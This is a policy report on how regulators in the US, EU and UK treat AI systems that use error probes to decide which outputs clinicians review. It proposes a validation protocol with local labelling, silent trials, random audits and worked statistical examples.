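The FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade and would benefit from it, since its clients could apply with less evidence. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The evidence on moving thresholds between hospitals supports its point about pre-sale studies, but monitoring finds an error only after it has reached a patient.

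Wilson Sonsini describes three forms of monitoring in the paper: repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift in the patients, data or model. Only the clinicians' review could directly measure the error rate among released outputs, and it would need a fairly large sample that includes them. A random sample of 100 outputs at site A would contain about 74 released outputs, with about two errors among them. At site B it would contain about 65, with about five errors, but roughly one sample in nine from site B would have two errors or fewer and look no worse than site A.

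On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including what should trigger a reassessment and how clinicians interact with the software. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the request didn't set new expectations.

The FDA's more general *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage AI devices throughout their lifetime. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it and drafting guidance on generative AI top priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It had been on the FDA's second-tier list the year before. The FDA has also withdrawn an older guidance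 document on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

### Who answers for a released error in the US

The manufacturer has to show that its device is safe and effective. Covington notes that this duty covers the finished product even when another company supplies the foundation model. The FDA is considering a voluntary system in which model developers would give the agency confidential information for manufacturers to cite, but manufacturers would still have to evaluate their own products.

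These requirements do not settle who compensates a patient harmed by an error in an output released without review, which depends mainly on state malpractice and product liability law. The exemption for decision support assumes that clinicians rely on their own judgement, which makes little sense if no clinician read the output. Responsibility could also be disputed if a hospital loosened the manufacturer's threshold to reduce its review queue. A contract stating who sets the threshold and who audits released outputs would make the facts easier to establish, though it would not bind an injured patient.

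### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The regulation also covers accessories, which include products intended to directly assist the medical function of a particular device. An error probe sold separately would probably qualify as an accessory if it is not itself a device.

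Hospitals can make devices for their own use without this independent assessment. Among other conditions, they must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs well enough, and they may not transfer the device to another legal entity. A hospital that built a probe under this exemption therefore could not simply give it to an unrelated hospital, even if the threshold worked there.

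The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI in devices that need independent assessment. Four of its articles bear directly on review triggers:

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Managing risks, and testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | Which metric to use, and how much error is acceptable |
| 14 | Oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its outputs | Whether people must see each output |
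| 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Whether the figures must cover released outputs separately |
| 72 | Collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life | Whether anyone must audit released outputs |

Article 14 is the hardest for a review trigger to satisfy, because nobody can override an output that is used without being read. A manufacturer could argue that people oversee the system as a whole by auditing samples and adjusting the threshold. Because the article requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, this argument might succeed for low-risk outputs but fail for urgent diagnoses.

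The EU AI Act doesn't require separate validation at each hospital. Article 10 comes closest, requiring training and test data to reflect the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose makes this necessary. A manufacturer that set its threshold on textbook-style questions would struggle to argue that they reflect a hospital's notes.

These duties were not yet binding on medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set them to take effect on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until August 2028. In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation governs these products and requires manufacturers to manage risks and monitor devices on the market.

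Under that regulation, a manufacturer generally has to involve the independent body again if a change could affect the device's safety or performance. A new base model almost certainly could, and the earlier experiments suggest that a new threshold could too. The AI Act has a separate provision for changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment, but it is written for systems that continue to learn after sale. It is unclear whether it covers resetting a threshold at each site.

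New EU product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by updates under its control. A patient harmed by a released error could therefore have a claim against the manufacturer if a faulty update to the base model or threshold caused the error.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, medical software comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. They apply to a probe that is part of a device, but they don't specify an error rate or require a hospital to test a threshold locally.

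The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using its AI Airlock programme to find out where these rules fall short. Manufacturers test products under the agency's supervision and work through regulatory problems with it. The pilot included software that drafts part of a radiology report, which is similar to the output a probe might check. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The agency could use that framework to clarify who must check a threshold when a product moves to another hospital.

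### Authorised devices that hold back outputs

No authorised device appears to use a hidden-state error probe to decide which outputs a clinician reviews. Sources disagree about whether any authorised device uses generative AI at all. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, as a language-model function that works under clinicians' supervision, and describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ over what counts as regulated use, since the language model handles the conversation but the protocol doesn't depend on its judgement.

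Older kinds of AI hold back some outputs. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease, gives no result when the photographs are too poor. That check covers image quality, so it wouldn't catch a confident mistake on a clear photograph. The FDA reported that, in a study of 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

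ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is closer to a review trigger. It reports a chest X-ray on its own only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It received EU certification as a class IIb device in 2022. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable devices and those in class III, the highest-risk class. A hospital considering ChestLink would therefore have to ask the company how many abnormal X-rays it releases as normal, and at which hospitals anyone has measured this.

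## What a regulator could require before a probe triggers review

A hospital can install a review trigger without knowing how many errors it will let through without review among local patients. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a validation protocol. Nobody appears to have published one for error probes, but existing rules and proposals for other medical AI contain many of the parts.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that testing a model on one or a few outside datasets can't show how it will perform at a new hospital. They propose testing the model at each hospital before use and regularly afterward. Awais and Rehman (2026) apply this idea to radiology in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental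 health notes, suggests a minimum local test. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) propose deferral rules for a system that drafts clinical guidelines, but they haven't tested the rules.

The table outlines a possible protocol. "Required" means medical device law already demands the step in general terms, and "inference" means the step follows from the experiments described earlier.

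| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use and the harm of a missed error | Required; a numerical error limit is an inference |
| 2. Freeze the base model, prompt, layer, probe and threshold | Inference |
| 3. Compare the probe with cheaper signals | Inference |
| 4. Have clinicians label a local sample | Proposed by Awais and Rehman and the *Practical Guide*; the sample sizes below are an inference |
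| 5. Run the system silently before use | Proposed by Youssef and colleagues |
| 6. Report results by site and patient group | Proposed by Awais and Rehman |
| 7. Monitor the system, and review everything if the threshold may have failed | Monitoring is required; Zhang and Fu propose a similar fallback; a random audit of released outputs is an inference |

### Fixing the error limit and the system

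The manufacturer first states which outputs the trigger covers, who reviews the flagged ones, what happens to the rest, and what harm a missed error could do. A 5% error rate among released outputs may be tolerable if the spine model's answers go into a research database, but probably not if surgeons use them to plan operations.

Regulators have no agreed accuracy threshold to copy. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm. He says nobody knows yet.

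*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026), a conceptual framework, accounts for harm by multiplying a case's uncertainty by the risk of the clinical decision and deferring the case if the product exceeds a limit set by each hospital or unit. With a limit of 0.3, a case with an uncertainty of 0.1 is released if its risk weight is 1 and deferred if it is 5. The framework would also allow an experienced specialist a looser limit than a junior doctor. That makes little sense when nobody reads the released output, because the specialist's experience can't help. A simpler rule for an error probe would set one limit for all errors, such as 5%, and a stricter one for serious errors, such as 1%.

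The manufacturer then freezes everything that affects the score, including the base model's version and numerical precision, the system prompt, the layer and token, the probe's weights and the threshold. Otherwise the hospital could validate one system and use another. The *Practical Guide* similarly recommends treating any change to a prompt as a significant system update.

A probe should also have to beat simpler signals on the same cases, such as P(True), token entropy and a classifier that sees only the input text. Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probe beat token entropy and self-consistency by 6 to 11 AUROC points but only matched P(True). The text comparison could follow Yuan and colleagues, who trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the first step of the model's written reasoning and compared it with a probe on the hidden state at that step.

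Li and colleagues offer a stricter design. They fixed their rules before looking at the labels, and one check required the lower confidence bound on the gain from hidden states to exceed 0.02. Only one of their four combinations of model and task passed. A regulator could borrow this design but compare the share of outputs that each signal releases at the same error limit. If P(True) releases as many as the probe, the hospital can use P(True) and would not need access to hidden states.

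### Labelling enough local outputs

Two clinicians should label each output independently, without seeing its error score, and a third should settle disagreements. The *Practical Guide* recommends at least 100 local notes, two clinicians, performance limits set in advance, and a kappa of at least 0.70. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.)

A hundred notes are enough to reveal gross failures but too few to certify a strict error limit. At site A, about 74 of them would be released, and the hospital could certify a 5% limit only if all 74 were correct. With a true error rate of 2.7%, all 74 would be correct about 13% of the time.

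Larger samples allow a few errors. For each sample size, the table gives the largest number of errors that would still support a 5% limit at 95% confidence. These figures assume that a single threshold is fixed before labelling and that each patient contributes one output.

| Labelled released outputs | Most errors allowed | Chance that site A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 24% |
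| 300 | 8 | 58% |
| 500 | 16 | 80% |

If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 300 would contain eight or fewer errors only 3.4% of the time. The chance of nine or fewer is 6.5%, so nine is too many. Site B, where 7.7% of released outputs are wrong, would pass less than 1% of the time with any of these sample sizes. Larger samples therefore mainly reduce the chance that a good system fails by bad luck.

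It takes far more labels to estimate the share of all errors that the threshold flags. If the true share is about 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, clinicians would have to label about 4,900 random outputs to find that many. If routine review has already labelled the flagged outputs reliably, about 3,000 released ones would be enough with site A's flag rates. Either number is more realistic for a manufacturer working with several hospitals than for a single clinic.

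Serious errors are rarer still. As with errors in general, 299 released outputs without a serious one would support a 1% limit, but they don't show what share of serious errors the threshold releases. To show that this share is below 10%, the sample would need at least 29 serious errors, all flagged. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, finding 29 would take about 2,900 labelled outputs. A manufacturer could plant serious errors so that fewer outputs need labelling, but a probe may respond differently to planted errors than to the model's own.

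### Running silently before use

The FDA's discussion paper lists silent running, or shadow deployment, as an option. Youssef and colleagues suggest testing first on past records, then silently on new cases. Past records can't reveal some problems, such as a fault in the live connection to the hospital's software.

An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, shows that a silent trial is practical. The hospital hid the AI's findings from radiologists, reviewed the findings afterwards, and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, notes that formal guidance on silent trials doesn't exist and that methods vary widely. A regulator would therefore have to specify basics such as how to sample outputs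 and how long the trial should run.

The next stage could show clinicians the flags while they still review every output, to test whether they miss more errors in unflagged outputs. Utah has started a pilot of AI-assisted prescription renewals in a similar way, with a practitioner authorising every request. Tanner reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board still recommended suspending the pilot because renewals require clinical reassessment.

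The UK may adopt staged approval more widely. The national commission that the MHRA set up recommended that new models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulates, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has accepted the recommendations, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The recommendations don't set an error limit for review triggers.

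### What the hospital should report

Suppose site A runs its system silently on 1,000 outputs and clinicians label all of them. Of the 100 errors, suppose 12 are serious and the threshold releases one of those. The report would look like this:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error among released outputs | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | At most 3.9% |
| Share of serious errors released | 1 of 12 (8%) | At most 34% |
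| Deferral rate | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 23% to 29% |

The second row is the weakest part of the evidence, which a report without confidence bounds would not show. The deferral rate matters because a system can meet any error limit by sending nearly every case to review.

A regulator should not accept AUROC alone, because it can stay the same while the error among released outputs nearly triples, as with sites A and B. It is still worth reporting because a low AUROC means that moving the threshold won't help much. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European imaging society, calls for both measures like AUROC and measures of how reliable the results are in the setting where clinicians use them.

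The hospital should report these figures separately for each site and for patient groups where errors are more likely or more harmful. Awais and Rehman would also separate results by scanner, imaging protocol and care setting. Most of these groups will be too small to certify. If a group has 20 released outputs and no errors, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. A regulator could require certification for a few high-risk groups, chosen in advance, and confidence bounds for the rest. If a high-risk group is too small to certify, the hospital could review every output for that group.

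### Events that void a threshold

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods vary between places and change over time. A passing result should therefore lapse when something important changes.

| Event | Why the threshold may fail | How the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, precision or prompt | Both the hidden states and the errors can change | Notice from the vendor; repeated tests on fixed cases |
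| New record template | The scores can shift | A change in scores or deferral rate |
| New scanner or imaging protocol | The images, or the reports based on them, can change | Equipment records; results by scanner |
| New case mix | The base error rate can change | Patient statistics; audit of released outputs |

The deferral rate gives a quick warning that needs no labels. Out of 200 outputs, site A would defer about 52 and site C about 29, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the rate can stay the same when two changes offset each other. If the base error rate rose to 25% while the probe's scores fell, the hospital could still defer 26% of outputs, with 10.5% of the released ones wrong.

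Only labels on released outputs can rule this out. Awais and Rehman suggest sampling disagreements, cases where the radiologist overrode the AI, and safety incidents. These samples are easy to collect and help find new kinds of failure, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because an error that nobody noticed produces no override or incident report. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026) quotes an unnamed public body that raised a similar concern in response to the commission's call for evidence and wants monitoring to cover false negatives and near misses.

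A random audit would fill this gap. Clinicians could label 100 randomly chosen released outputs each month and suspend the trigger if six or more are wrong. At site A's error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the error rate rose to site B's 7.7%, the audit would have a 79% chance of detecting the increase in the first month and a 96% chance within two months.

After an alarm or any event in the table, the hospital should go back to reviewing everything until a new test passes. Zhang and Fu similarly propose stopping their guideline system if a stage falls below a preset standard. The hospital needs enough staff for this, since reviewing everything would almost quadruple site A's review workload. The hospital also needs to name in advance a person who can suspend the trigger, as Awais and Rehman recommend for AI models in general.

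Planned changes could be less disruptive. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes predetermined change control plans in which monitoring both triggers an update and tests whether it worked. For a probe, the old threshold could stay in use while the updated system runs silently in parallel.

### Whether small hospitals can afford this

At the earlier estimate of 4.5 minutes per output, two clinicians would need a combined 45 hours to label the same 300 outputs. At 1,000 outputs a month, site A's trigger saves about 55 hours of review a month, so the first month's saving exceeds the time spent labelling. The monthly audit then uses 15 of the hours saved.

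The trigger is much less worthwhile for a hospital with 100 outputs a month. It would need four months to collect 300 released outputs and another eight to recover the time spent labelling them. Two clinicians auditing all 74 released outputs each month would need 11 hours, twice the time the trigger saves. At that volume, reviewing every output takes less time and is safer.

Studies of simpler models report the same tension. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a three-hospital study of infections after surgery, found that updating the model with local data improved its ranking at two similar hospitals. But it also notes that updating takes many patient records, laborious data preparation and monitoring at each site. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a UK charity, said in response to the commission that the real test is whether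 the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

In the US, hospitals may have to do more of this work themselves. A new federal rule removes the requirement to disclose standard information about predictive AI tools in certified health software, according to the blog post *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026). The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends local validation and continuous monitoring in guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI (*Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*, HPN Online). In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification programme (DHInsights, 2026). The programme doesn't evaluate individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so a certified hospital could still have a badly set threshold.

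### When clinicians disagree about errors

Disagreements among clinicians affect the results of any protocol that depends on their labels. Even a few false labels matter when errors are rare. If clinicians wrongly mark 2% of correct outputs as errors, site A's error rate among released outputs appears to be 4.6% instead of 2.7%. A sample of 300 would then contain about 14 apparent errors, and the system would fail. If clinicians instead miss 30% of real errors, site B's error rate appears to be 5.4% instead of 7.7%.

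A minimum kappa doesn't solve this, because kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if clinicians nearly always agree. Suppose two clinicians each mark five of 100 outputs as wrong, with three outputs marked by both. They agree on 96 outputs, but kappa is only 0.58, below the *Practical Guide*'s minimum.

Labels are still useful when clinicians disagree about them, but errors need to be defined more carefully. Before labelling starts, the hospital could list what counts as an error and as a serious error, with examples, and exclude harmless differences in wording. It could then calculate the results separately with each clinician's labels. If the system passes with one set and fails with the other, the evidence isn't strong enough to justify releasing outputs without review.

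### When no threshold passes

A strict limit may rule out a trigger altogether. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not certify any threshold at a 5% limit, and they cite a study of object recognition in which a model had to withhold more than 80% of its claims to keep hallucinations below 5%. Zhang and Fu note that too much deferral can delay care and hold back sound recommendations.

How much this matters depends on what the trigger would replace. If clinicians now check every output, the trigger removes that check from the outputs it doesn't flag, so a regulator has good reason to insist on the limit. If the trigger fails the test, clinicians keep checking everything, which takes time but leaves patients as well protected as before. If nobody checks the outputs now, even a trigger that catches only half of the errors would protect patients better than banning it would. A regulator could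 allow such a trigger as an extra warning without certification, as long as the vendor doesn't present unflagged outputs as safe. The hospital would still have to watch for clinicians becoming less careful.

### Validation at each site, centrally or by region

The remaining choice is who collects the labels.

| | Full validation at every site | Central validation with local checks | Pooled regional labels |
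|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from each hospital | About 5,000 | 100 to 300 | About 30, with ten hospitals |
| What the labels can show | All measures for that hospital | Flagged share of errors centrally; error among released outputs locally | Average error across the region |
| Main weakness | Too expensive for most hospitals | Central results may not apply locally | The average can hide one bad hospital |

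Pooling labels across hospitals requires the least labelling but is the most misleading option. If ten hospitals each label 30 released outputs and find eight errors in total, the pooled error rate is 2.7% and the region passes at a 5% limit. But all eight errors could come from one hospital, where 27% of the sampled outputs would then be wrong. Pooled labels are better suited to training probes and to studying rare serious errors, because no single hospital has enough cases of these errors.

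Central validation with local checks is the most practical of the three options. The manufacturer could run the 5,000-label study and the comparison with cheaper signals at several hospitals, and each new hospital would then measure the error among its own released outputs. *Legible Failures* (2026), a non-medical study, found that a frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested, under three kinds of shift. It also notes that refitting the detector for each setting would take more resources. This gives some support for training the probe centrally and reusing it at new sites, but not for reusing its threshold without a local check.

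Small hospitals could use a lighter entry test, modelled on the monthly audit. They would label 100 released outputs and start using the trigger unless six or more were wrong. Site A would pass 95% of the time, but site B would also pass 21% of the time, so this test is reasonable only for low-harm outputs and with continued audits.

If a local check fails, the hospital may not be free to fix the problem itself. Awais and Rehman distinguish between testing a product, which they expect every hospital to do, and retraining it, which almost always requires the vendor and regulatory review. Whether a hospital can adjust the threshold itself depends on the product's specifications. An approved change plan could settle this in advance.

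Device regulators can't impose any of this on software outside their remit. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA doesn't regulate some AI scribes as devices if they only transcribe, summarise or draft text for a clinician to review. Hospitals could put the protocol into their purchase contracts instead. The commission recommends contracts that set out each party's risk controls. Those contracts could state who pays for the labels, who audits released outputs and who can suspend the trigger.
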